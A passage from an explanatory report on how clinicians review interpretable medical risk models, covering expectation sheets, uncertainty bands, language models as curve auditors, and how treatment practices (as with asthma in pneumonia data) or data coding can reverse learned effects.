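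*CHiLL* (McInerney et al., 2023) compared a model's coefficients with expectations collected from a radiologist in advance. The radiologist wrote 105 yes-or-no questions about chest X-ray reports, such as whether the patient had an enlarged heart, and noted which of twelve findings each question should help to predict. A language model answered the questions from the reports, and a linear model used the answers as features, learning a coefficient for each. *CHiLL* ranked the features by coefficient and calculated an AUC for each finding, here the probability that a feature the radiologist had linked to the finding ranks above one the radiologist had not. The AUC averaged 0.67 across the twelve findings. It was above 0.5, the level expected from a random order, for ten of them, but only 0.29 for lung opacity.

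The results for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, show how much the timing of the judgement can matter. Only two of the ten features with the highest coefficients were on the list the radiologist had made in advance. When the radiologist later reviewed the top fifteen coefficients, most seemed to match clinical expectations. McInerney and colleagues point out that the advance list was not exhaustive, which probably explains part of the difference. But it is also easier to justify a coefficient while looking at it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

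One coefficient for atelectasis (lung collapse) still looked wrong. "Apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung, suggests a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung and a cause of collapse. The model counted it as evidence against atelectasis. McInerney and colleagues speculate that radiologists who find something as urgent as a pneumothorax often don't also report the collapse. This is a good hypothesis, which a team could test by having someone re-read a sample of the X-rays. Until then, the review record should still list the coefficient as a disagreement.

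They also list three possible causes of a counterintuitive weight: the software extracted the feature incorrectly, the data contain a correlation that does not hold elsewhere, or, less probably, the expert was wrong. A weight that contradicts the expert's written expectation is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that the model has made an error.

Some rows of the sheet will stay empty because no clinician can say what to expect of those features, which also means no one can disagree with their curves. The readmission model, for example, included features such as the three-day trend in blood chloride, and the team found trends and measures of spread harder to understand than ordinary values. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians choose the features beforehand, which would remove most of the empty rows.

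### Whether doctors can read the curves

Most doctors have never seen a risk curve. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested whether doctors could read one. Twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department in Münster watched a ten-minute video, then worked through eight plots from a model that predicts death in hospital. Four plots showed a single feature and four showed a pair of features. Two plots of each type contradicted medical knowledge.

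The doctors first read values off the plots and got 91% of 192 answers right. Most of the errors were rounding mistakes or misreadings, such as giving the value of the neighbouring step. They then answered yes-or-no questions about the curves, such as whether a respiratory rate of 35 carried a lower predicted risk than a rate of 30, and got 83% of 360 answers right. Guessing would have given about 50%. If the doctors either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about two answers in three.

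Medical specialists scored 89% and residents 78%. The doctors understood plots that contradicted medical knowledge about as well as other plots, so there is no sign that they saw what they expected to see. Their median confidence rating was "certain", although they got one statement in six wrong. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their ability to understand such plots. The people running a review can guard against this by asking each reviewer to say which way a curve runs before judging it.

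The evidence is limited to one department and a questionnaire the researchers designed themselves. The test also did not measure whether the doctors' decisions would have improved the model.

The doctors' complaints are useful for preparing the plots. The doctors struggled with curves that jumped up and down over small changes in the feature, steps too narrow to see, odd values at the extremes, and pale heat maps that showed only a weak signal. Hegselmann and colleagues recommend dividing each feature into fewer steps than their software's default of 256 and agreeing with clinicians on cut-offs for implausible measurements, of which they had removed 157. Related curves should be shown side by side. In their model, the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS), which measures level of consciousness, and its component scores had separate curves, so no single curve showed the effect of a patient's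 consciousness.

The number of curves also needs a limit. The readmission team spent four hours reviewing 85 plots, or about three minutes each. At that pace, the 1,423 features they started with would have taken 71 hours, so they used software to pick the most important ones first. However, the software may drop a feature that would have helped the reviewers recognise a misleading effect in another.

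### Patient counts

A bar chart of patient numbers under each risk curve shows reviewers which parts of the curve matter. The readmission team could ignore wiggles in regions with few patients. The charts also exposed a fault that nobody had raised before. The model gave a lower risk to patients whose partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, had peaked between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team recognised from the charts that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The five curves for this test reflected the old procedure and would not hold for future patients, so the team removed them all.

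### How software computes an uncertainty band

An uncertainty band shows how much a curve might have changed if the hospital had trained the model on different patients. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the software refits the model on many random resamples of the patients. At each value of the feature, the band covers the middle 95% of the refitted curves' heights. If the refits give asthma an average contribution of −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the band runs from about −1.0 to −0.2.

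Bootstrap bands can be much too narrow. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested them on simulated data with known true curves. With 1,000 cases and 250 resamples, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 29% of the time with five features and 51% with twenty. These figures are for the sum of all the curves, and the coverage of a single curve may differ, but they are still a good reason to treat a bootstrap band as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

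Fang and colleagues offer a method that needs no refitting. Instead of adding each new tree to the curve, it keeps a running average:

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) · old curve + (λ/b) · new tree

Here b is the number of the training round and λ the learning rate. After enough rounds, apart from a known scaling factor, the height of the curve at a value x settles down to a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data:

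f(x) = r1·y1 + r2·y2 + … + rn·yn

The weights r depend on how often the trees put each training case in the same group as x. If every outcome contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the height has a standard deviation of

σ · √(r1² + r2² + … + rn²)

and a 95% band extends 1.96 times that far on either side. In the same simulations, a variant of this method covered the truth about 95% of the time. Its intervals were five to seven times as wide as the bootstrap's, and its predictions were less accurate. The bands also narrow slowly as data accumulate. Their width shrinks with the cube root of the number of patients, so halving it takes eight times as many.

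The theory applies to continuous outcomes, such as body weight. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work, so a team predicting deaths will probably still need the bootstrap.

### When the band crosses zero

A centred curve that rises steadily has to cross zero, and its band will usually include zero at that point. This is not evidence that the feature has no effect.

To judge an effect's direction, reviewers need a band for the difference between two points on the curve. In each refit, the software subtracts the contribution at the lower value from the contribution at the higher one. For asthma, it subtracts the contribution of "no" from that of "yes".

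Suppose the band for this difference runs from −1.3 to +0.1. Asthma might then multiply the odds of death by between 0.27 and 1.1. The data neither establish that asthma lowers the predicted risk nor rule out a large effect, so "unsure" is the right entry. The model will still lower the log-odds of every asthmatic patient by its best estimate, so the curve still needs a decision. If the band instead ran from −0.05 to +0.05, the effect would change the odds by at most about 5%, and its sign would hardly matter.

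If the whole band lies on the unexpected side of zero, the pattern is probably present in the hospital's data, but the band doesn't show what caused it. Reviewers should also expect some false alarms, because among 67 features with no effect, correct 95% bands would exclude zero for about three.

### Judging alone, then together

The twelve doctors in Münster also had to say whether they would include each of the eight plots in a model for clinical use. Hegselmann and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 for their answers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Some doctors included most of the plots and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only plots that matched their medical knowledge.

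With so little agreement, the choice of reviewer can determine which effects stay in the model. If reviewers give their verdicts separately, the team can at least see this, whereas in an open discussion the others may go along with whoever speaks first. The form should also have separate questions for whether a curve runs against the written expectation and whether it should stay in the model. The first is mostly a matter of reading the curve correctly, but the second depends on how much error a reviewer is willing to tolerate, which the team needs to agree on before the review.

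The readmission team did agree on its criteria in advance. It consisted of a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician in charge of the department's data systems, and the developer of the model. They discussed each plot together, so there is no record of how often they would have disagreed, and they expect that another team would have made different choices. They looked for four problems:

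| Problem | Plots with the problem | Plots removed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces disparities in care | 0 | 0 |
| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Impossible to interpret | 17 | 10 |

A plot could have more than one problem. The team removed 18 of the 85 plots and kept 15 others that had problems, because it removed a plot only when the problem was clear and affected many patients. The age curve, for example, stayed in the model despite a peak at 60 that nobody could explain. The team removed all five pairwise terms, even though the software had ranked them as the five most important, because it could read the heat maps but could not tell what the patterns meant for patients.

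Hegselmann and colleagues tested the model on later patients at each stage. The precision-recall score is their main measure, and random guessing would have scored about 0.06:

| Model | Precision-recall score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single-feature curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| The 80 selected curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The 80 curves and 5 pairwise terms | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| The 67 curves left after the review | 0.119 | 0.680 |

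They conclude that the review improved performance on the later patients, which suggests that the model generalises better. The review did raise both scores compared with the 85-term model that the team inspected. However, the model with 80 curves and no pairwise terms already had an AUC of 0.681, so the gain probably came from dropping the pairwise terms, which had made the model worse. Removing 13 curves as well left the AUC unchanged and lowered the precision-recall score from 0.130 to 0.119, a difference well within the reported spread of about 0.02. The results support the more modest claim that clinicians can remove the curves they distrust with little measurable loss of accuracy.

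### Reviewing the model while it is being built

The readmission team reviewed a finished model and could only keep or remove its parts. Feng and colleagues instead made review part of model development in a framework called HACHI. A language model reads clinical notes and proposes yes-or-no questions about the patient, and the answers become the features of a small linear model. Clinicians and data scientists then examine the coefficients, the extracted answers and the patients with incorrect predictions, and change the instructions or the data before the next round.

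The brain injury model went through four rounds. In the first, besides the brain bleed, the team found a feature for whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale. It raised the predicted risk, but it reflected how doctors write notes rather than the child's condition. The team removed patients who already had scan results and required every question to be about the patient. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.90, as expected when a model loses information it won't have in use.

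In the second round, a normal coma score in children aged two or over received a coefficient of +1.50, so being fully conscious raised the predicted risk. In response, the team accepted a new feature only if its coefficient had the sign that the language model had predicted in advance. The AUC stayed at 0.90. The published account gives no reason for the positive coefficient. Clinicians could have filled in a sheet of expected signs instead, which would have served the same purpose and recorded whose judgement they reflected.

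The third review compared the hospital's two sites and found an AUC of 0.93 at one and 0.71 at the other. Three quarters of the patients came from the first site, where loss of consciousness was a much better predictor. After the team gave both sites equal weight, the second site's AUC rose to 0.80 and the first site's did not fall. The final model included "head trauma" as a risk factor, which seemed odd because all the children had suspected head injuries. The team checked the extracted answers before accepting an explanation, and found that in about 5% of cases nobody had witnessed an injury and there was no reliable history.

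The second HACHI project, on kidney injury after surgery, suggests that an informal review can miss a coefficient with an unexpected sign. Doctors usually regard anaemia before an operation as a risk factor for kidney injury, but in the project's first round a low hematocrit, which indicates anaemia, had a coefficient of −1.01 and so lowered the predicted risk. The feedback Feng and colleagues report for that round mentions missing surgical factors and vague definitions, but not the hematocrit. The feature disappeared in the next round, but apparently not because anyone had objected to its direction.

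Each round took the team one to two hours. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) puts the total at under eight hours and says that testing in real clinical settings is still to come. It is also unclear when best to involve reviewers. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), which reflects on building HACHI, reports that clinicians' feedback went well beyond what the developers expected, and suggests that involving clinicians at better times could improve the results further.

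### Language models as additional reviewers

A language model can also read the finished curves. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted each curve of an additive model into a list of values and gave GPT-4 one curve at a time. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It also mistakenly described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, although most of the 9 came close to that pattern.

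Asked for surprising patterns in the pneumonia model, GPT-4 pointed out that predicted risk fell once creatinine passed about 5. It suggested that there were few such patients or that they had received more aggressive care, and noted that the uncertainty band was wide. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. However, the answer gave two explanations for one curve without testing either, and written expectations are meant to restrain this habit.

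A language model might repeat what it learned about a subject in training and ignore the curve. To check this, Bordt and colleagues took a model of survival on the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 described the reversed effect and called it counterintuitive. Bordt and colleagues regard such answers as hypotheses for experts to verify. For more medical examples, they refer to a longer 2023 paper by Lengerich and colleagues. Neither study tested whether the surprising effects held in new patients.

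In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model could find flaws like these. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, including two explainable boosting machines, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. In eight copies, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor. Each of the other 16 had either a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low or an implausible step in a curve. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without being told that flaws had been planted. It had access only to the models' predictions, even for the boosting machines, although a hospital could also have given it their curves.

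Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other things. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the model, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not there. A clinical team that added such a list to its agenda without checking it would spend much of the meeting on trivial points.

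Liu and Yang also asked Astra to list relationships in the models that would surprise a doctor. It listed 601 in the eight unaltered models, and 11% of these relationships held up in patients who had joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features with random directions. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that had also passed the test on the training data, 33% held up, about the same as the 30% for an ordinary statistical search. A surprising curve picked out by a language model is therefore much more likely to be noise than a discovery.

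Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws without a language model. To find reversed effects, it used a list of ten established risk factors for stroke and reported any whose average effect in the model was negative. The task was easier because Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw they had planted, and each reversed factor had a sizeable effect to begin with. Still, this comparison matters most for a clinical review, because a clinician's sheet of expected directions is the same kind of list. A computer can check every curve against that sheet in seconds, so the reviewers can spend their time on the mismatches and on the features for which nobody could state an expected direction.

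A language model is best used after the clinicians have recorded their own verdicts, so that its explanations do not influence them. Someone should check each of its reports against the plotted curve before the discussion. The review produces a list of curves with a verdict and a reason for each. The team then has to find out why the disputed curves look wrong before using an editing tool such as GAM Changer.

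## When treatment makes sick patients look safe

When a model predicts a lower risk of death for asthmatic patients, the reviewer should first ask how doctors treat them. If doctors treat asthmatic patients sooner or more aggressively than others, and the treatment works, fewer of them die, and a model trained on those deaths will assign asthma a protective effect. This problem, called the treatment paradox, is the most important cause of sign errors because it affects the patients doctors worry about most. Collecting more records from the same hospitals won't remove it, since those records will reflect the same treatment practices.

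### The pneumonia project

In the 1990s, a team in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. They trained models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within 60 days, as about 11% did.

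All of these patients were in hospital, but the question was who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume, as they openly state, that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They explain that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical, because some severely ill people would end up at home.

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained a program on the same records to produce if-then rules. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. The project's doctors wanted the death rate among patients labelled "low risk" to be no more than about 1%. With one setting that met this target, the program labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died.

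All 1,521 had received hospital care, so this result doesn't show that sending a third of the patients home would be safe. If intensive care had saved an asthmatic patient's life, the test counted "low risk" as a correct prediction for that patient.

### The asthma rule and the neural network

A rule learner on the project produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care.

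The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided not to use them on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the asthma effect alone would not have ruled the networks out, since the team could, for example, have removed the asthma feature or retrained the networks without asthmatic patients. The team worried that the networks had learned similar effects that nobody had noticed. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk, and its predictions might have supported sending these women home. The team preferred logistic regression because, although it had learned the asthma effect too, anyone could see the negative coefficient and change it.

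The team gave up less accuracy than the usual account suggests. On the 14,199 inpatients, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. Caruana and colleagues mention one data set with a larger gap, 0.86 against 0.77. These figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied a different group of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Its outcome also included severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.774 there when trained on all 1,601 training patients but 0.828 when trained on only 1,200 of them, so part of the gap came from one unusually poor fit. The rule-based model reached 0.851.

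### What the additive model showed

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatients with an additive model built from boosted trees, using the original division into training and test patients. They report these AUCs:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single-feature curves | 0.854 |
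| Additive model with ten pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen for age and the laboratory values. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which suggests that most of its lead over logistic regression came from fitting detailed curves to the original values.

The additive model had also learned the asthma effect. It gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, which the team had not noticed in the 1990s. In a 2017 account, Caruana added heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that all these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted further investigation before anyone changed the chest pain and lung disease terms. All these effects concern death from pneumonia. The readmission model in the same 2015 paper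 used different patients from a different source.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of these effects in the same pneumonia records. Chest pain cut the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. A 20% cut in the odds lowers a risk of 10% only to 8.2%, but it could change where a patient is treated. If a hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 5%, an asthmatic patient would go home because the same cut had lowered their predicted risk from 6% to 4.9%.

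The treatment explanation is plausible for asthma, but these records can't confirm it because none of the 46 features shows what treatment a patient received. Hospital admission can't explain the difference by itself, since every patient in the data was admitted. Asthmatic patients must have differed in some other way, such as arriving earlier or receiving more intensive care. Hospitals may also have admitted them with milder pneumonia as a precaution, in which case they would have survived more often even if their treatment was no better than other patients'.

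For chest pain, the explanation depends on what the feature means. Caruana and colleagues call it a history of chest pain, which suggests patients who were already seeing a doctor about their heart. Cooper and colleagues, who list the same 46 features, call it pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Such pain might bring people to hospital sooner, or be more common in patients who were likely to recover anyway. A reviewer should check a feature's original definition before explaining its effect.

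### How treatment reverses an effect

Suppose a hospital treats some pneumonia patients in intensive care and the rest on an ordinary ward. All the numbers here are invented:

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | 20% | 12% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 5% | 3% |
| Observed risk of death | 6.5% | 10.2% |

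The observed risk is the average of the two risks, weighted by the share of patients who received each kind of care. For patients with asthma, this is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. Asthma raises the risk of death both on the ward and in intensive care, but patients with asthma die at a lower rate than other patients because 90% of them receive intensive care.

An additive model that uses asthma as its only feature would put an asthmatic patient's log-odds of death 0.49 below those of a patient without asthma. If nobody received intensive care, asthma would raise the log-odds by 0.61. A more accurate model would be no safer, because 6.5% is the true death rate among the hospital's asthmatic patients.

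The sign of the learned effect depends on how the hospital uses its beds. With these numbers, asthma looks protective only if more than about 65% of asthmatic patients receive intensive care. If a shortage of beds reduced that share to 50%, their observed risk would be 12.5%, and a model trained on the new data would learn that asthma is dangerous, even though the disease itself had not changed.

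Suppose the hospital trusts the first model and stops giving asthmatic patients intensive care. Deaths among these patients would rise from 65 to 200 per 1,000.

### Curves that turn at a treatment threshold

For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, treatment can reverse the whole effect. With a laboratory value, doctors often start treatment only above or below a certain level, so the risk curve may change direction there and look normal elsewhere. Lengerich and colleagues searched for such changes in the pneumonia data and in three editions of the MIMIC intensive care records, which cover about three decades at one Boston hospital.

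Their main example is creatinine, which rises as the kidneys fail, so the risk for untreated patients should keep rising with it. In the latest edition, with 76,540 hospital stays, the curve instead peaks near 3.5 mg/dL and falls at higher values. Two widely used scores for severity of illness, APACHE II and SOFA, have a threshold at 3.5. Risk also fell above about 5 mg/dL in the pneumonia data, the pattern that GPT-4 had flagged as surprising.

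Lengerich and colleagues used simulations to show how treatment can produce such shapes. They started with one risk curve for untreated patients and another for treated patients, then varied how strictly doctors followed a treatment threshold. If doctors treat everyone above the threshold and nobody below it, observed risk can drop suddenly at that value. If they follow the threshold loosely, the drop spreads out and the curve has a hump. There is no drop if treatment begins exactly where the treated risk falls below the untreated risk. A drop may therefore mean that some patients just below the threshold would have benefited from treatment.

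To find these shapes automatically, they fitted explainable boosting machines, which can learn sudden jumps, and used 100 random resamples of the patients to estimate the uncertainty. At each step of a curve f, they replaced the jump with a sloping line, giving a second curve f*, and compared how probable each version made the recorded outcomes:

T = log P(outcomes | f) − log P(outcomes | f*)

A large positive T is evidence of a real jump. To find humps, they looked for places where the slope changes sign and kept only the peaks. A valley usually marks a healthy range with danger on both sides, but few measurements are naturally most dangerous in the middle of their range.

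The search also found these patterns:

| Feature | Data | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Pneumonia | Risk climbs between 30 and 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Risk jumps once pressure falls below 80 mmHg |
| Blood sodium | All three MIMIC editions | Risk rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 |
| Age | MIMIC | Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 fade over the years, but one at 80 remains |

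The sodium curve has a clear sign error. Patients with sodium levels above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range, so a hospital that ranked patients by this curve would put some of the most urgent cases last.

Treatment explains some of the other patterns less well. If doctors began an effective treatment once blood pressure fell below 80, risk should drop there, but it jumps. Risk also jumps at age 80, possibly because doctors treat people over 80 less aggressively. The pneumonia database recorded normal urea values as zero, and according to Cooper and colleagues the abnormal range began at 30. The steep climb in risk therefore begins where the actual measurements begin, and the recording method may have contributed to it.

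### Whether treatment explains the curves

The latest MIMIC edition records treatments, so Lengerich and colleagues could check whether treatment rates changed at the points where the risk curves turned. They plotted how often patients received particular treatments at each laboratory value. Continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients, became much more common at a creatinine of 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. Doctors also gave more water and electrolytes to patients at the sodium level where risk began to fall.

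Changes over time provide further evidence. High urea had a large effect on predicted risk in the early 2000s and a small one in the 2010s. Lengerich and colleagues attribute this change to better treatment and to doctors' use of scores that combine urea with other measurements. The fall in risk at high creatinine became steeper between the second and third editions, as one would expect if treatment for kidney failure had improved.

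This evidence is stronger than the evidence on asthma in the pneumonia data, but it doesn't show that dialysis caused the fall. People with long-standing kidney disease can live for years on regular dialysis with very high creatinine, while a value of 4 in someone else may mean their kidneys have just failed. The right-hand end of the curve may therefore include more patients in stable condition, who would have survived more often anyway. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause will require prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned starting point.

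They also suggest that wider use of renal replacement therapy could help patients with lower creatinine. The curve is a good reason to study this, but it cannot show that earlier dialysis would help, because patients at 3 mg/dL differ from those at 6 mg/dL in other ways besides treatment.

### Forecasting deaths and deciding on care

In the invented hospital, 6.5% is the correct forecast of how many asthmatic patients will die if doctors continue to treat them as they do now. Deciding whether an asthmatic patient needs intensive care requires the 20% risk of death without it, not the 6.5%, which includes the effect of giving intensive care to nine in ten of these patients.

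Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict its costs. The company needs to know how many patients will survive under the care they actually receive, so a model in which asthma lowers the risk is more useful to it. Such a model is also more useful for comparing death rates between hospitals, which was the main reason for collecting the pneumonia records. If asthmatic patients usually do well under current care, a hospital where many of them die should stand out. Reversing the sign of the asthma effect would make the model worse for both purposes. But it would make the model safer for choosing whom to send home, which is why doctors later edited a version of the pneumonia model by hand.

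*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the pneumonia problem as a mismatch between the recorded outcome and the intended one. The hospitals recorded deaths correctly, but the team wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same quality of care. Checking the records for errors would not have solved the problem, because doctors' good care caused the mismatch.

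Treatment can also distort an effect without reversing it. *Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records* (2023) discusses SCORE2, a score for the risk of heart disease and stroke. Some people in the data behind it were probably already taking preventive drugs, so the score may underestimate risk and miss people who would benefit from statins. A reviewer could easily overlook this kind of distortion. If half of the asthmatic patients in the invented hospital received intensive care, asthma would raise the log-odds by 0.23, compared with 0.61 without intensive care. The effect would have the sign clinicians expect but be less than half the size needed for the decision.

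Even a correct estimate of untreated risk isn't enough to decide who should get a scarce bed, because patients also differ in how much intensive care would help them. In the invented hospital, intensive care saves 15 in every 100 asthmatic patients and 9 in every 100 others, so asthmatic patients have both the higher untreated risk and the larger benefit. But a dying patient may have a very high risk with or without intensive care, and would gain little from the bed. Models of untreated risk, discussed later under refitting, don't estimate this benefit.

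### Recognising and confirming the treatment paradox

The most useful question to ask clinicians is what they do differently when they see the feature. They should answer before seeing the risk curve, for the same reason that they write down their expectations in advance. The treatment paradox is a strong candidate explanation if the feature is visible early, it prompts faster or more intensive care, and an effective treatment exists, but a poor one if nobody acts on the feature.

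A sign error caused by treatment will usually appear in different kinds of model, as the asthma effect did in the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model. Conditions that receive similar care may also show similar effects, as chronic lung disease did. For a laboratory value, the reviewer should compare any peak in the risk curve with the thresholds in local guidelines. These clues narrow the possibilities but don't prove the cause, so a case such as the reversed effect of tumour stage in a bladder cancer model, discussed later, still needs its own investigation.

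The first step is to check whether treatment differed. For asthma, a team could compare how soon patients with and without asthma received antibiotics and how many in each group went to intensive care. If asthmatic patients received the same care as other patients with equally severe pneumonia, the team should look for another explanation.

Comparing treated with untreated patients can mislead. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) reports on intensive care patients who scored below 8 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. Of the 6,493 who had a breathing tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 without one. The tube may have saved some patients, but doctors often sedate people who have one, and sedation lowers the coma score, so some of these patients may have had less brain damage than their score suggested. Doctors may also have decided against a tube for patients who were already dying.

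The same difficulty arises if the team adds treatment to the pneumonia model as a feature. In the invented hospital, this would give the asthma coefficient the correct sign, because asthma raises the risk both in intensive care and on the ward. In a real hospital, asthmatic patients may enter intensive care as a precaution, while other patients are admitted there only when close to death. Asthma would then still look protective in intensive care. If the coefficient becomes positive after the adjustment, that supports the treatment explanation, but a coefficient that stays negative doesn't rule it out.

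A better comparison is across hospitals or periods with different treatment practices. If treatment is responsible, asthma should look most protective where asthmatic patients receive the most intensive care. The 2,287 patients in the 2005 study came partly from Pittsburgh and Boston, which the researchers had chosen because doctors there seemed to manage pneumonia differently. Such data would suit this comparison if they included enough asthmatic patients from each city.

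The team can also change the outcome the model predicts. In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues counted an initial admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock as a bad outcome, even if the patient survived. An asthmatic patient saved by intensive care would then no longer count as evidence that asthma is low risk, though one admitted only as a precaution still would. If asthma lowered the risk of death but raised the risk of this broader outcome, treatment would probably explain the difference.

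The strongest test of the finished tool is a trial like the one Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997, which would give the model to a random subset of clinicians and compare how their patients fared, and how many went home, with the results of clinicians who didn't have it. Doctors would still make every decision, so no sick patient would be assigned to home care at random. The trial would show whether the tool is safe to use, but not why asthma had a negative effect. Few teams will be able to run such a trial for every disputed curve, and many won't have treatment records either. Teams with neither option should record treatment as a suspected cause and check the other possible explanations before changing the model.

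## Other reasons an effect points the wrong way, and how to tell them apart

Treatment is only one reason a model may learn an unexpected effect. Other reasons are coding errors, values filled in by software, chance, how patients were selected for the data, a missing feature, and overlapping features. Some of these make the effect wrong for every purpose, but others produce a correct effect that only looks wrong, and reversing it will make the model worse.

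Checking how a hospital coded a feature in its records is a sensible first step, because it can take only minutes and every later check assumes that the coding is right.

### Coding errors and badly drawn categories

Suppose a database codes asthma as 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no", but the developer assumes that the higher number means "yes". The asthma effect will then have the right size but the wrong sign. Reviewers would notice a reversed outcome code at once because it would turn every curve upside down, but they could much more easily miss one reversed feature among 46.

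Mixed units can make part of a risk curve point the wrong way. A creatinine of 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L. If one of two hospitals reports in µmol/L and nobody converts the values, its healthy patients will appear at around 80, far to the right of the other hospital's patients with kidney failure. Predicted risk will rise and then fall, much as it does when doctors treat patients with high creatinine. Plotting each hospital's values separately would show the mistake.

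Sometimes the coding is correct and the reviewer misreads it. In the intensive care data that Agarwal and colleagues used for their neural additive model, the kidney score runs from 0 for normal to 4 for severe failure, but a higher score on the Glasgow Coma Scale means a more alert patient, so risk should fall as that score rises. Temperature is also coded, with 4 for normal, and the model's risks for the two coldest categories were out of order. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether this was noise, a data problem or a real effect. Reviewers can check the coding by reading the data dictionary and comparing a sample of database entries with the patients' charts.

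The cutoff used to define a category can reverse an effect even when the data are accurate. One study predicted which newborns would have metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid that can follow a lack of oxygen. Fever increases the mother's oxygen consumption, so the researchers expected it to raise the risk. The odds ratio was 0.86 with a fever threshold of 37.8°C, which made fever look protective, but 1.43 with a threshold of 38.5°C. A team can check for this by trying other thresholds or, better, by fitting a curve to the temperature itself.

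### Values that software filled in

Many models can't run until missing values in hospital records are filled in. The P/F ratio, the ratio of oxygen in a patient's arterial blood to oxygen in the air they breathe, is low when the lungs work poorly. Doctors often don't measure it in patients whose lungs seem healthy. In the intensive care data, most patients had no measurement, so their missing values were filled in with the average, 332.

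The risk curve of Agarwal and colleagues drops sharply at exactly that value. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found the same drop with two other kinds of additive model. As an invented example, if 100 patients really have a ratio near 332 and a 15% risk of death, and 900 unmeasured patients assigned that ratio have a 5% risk, the observed risk at 332 is 6%. A patient whose ratio really is 332 would then get a risk estimate of 6% instead of 15%.

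Agarwal and colleagues give two clues for recognising such a dip. It occurs at the feature's average, and the risk there moves towards that of patients who are healthy in that respect. The dip's location depends on how the team filled in missing values. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) repeated each patient's last measurement until a new one arrived. If there was no earlier measurement, they used a default chosen by a clinician, such as 1.0 mg/dL for creatinine. With their method, a dip would appear at the default.

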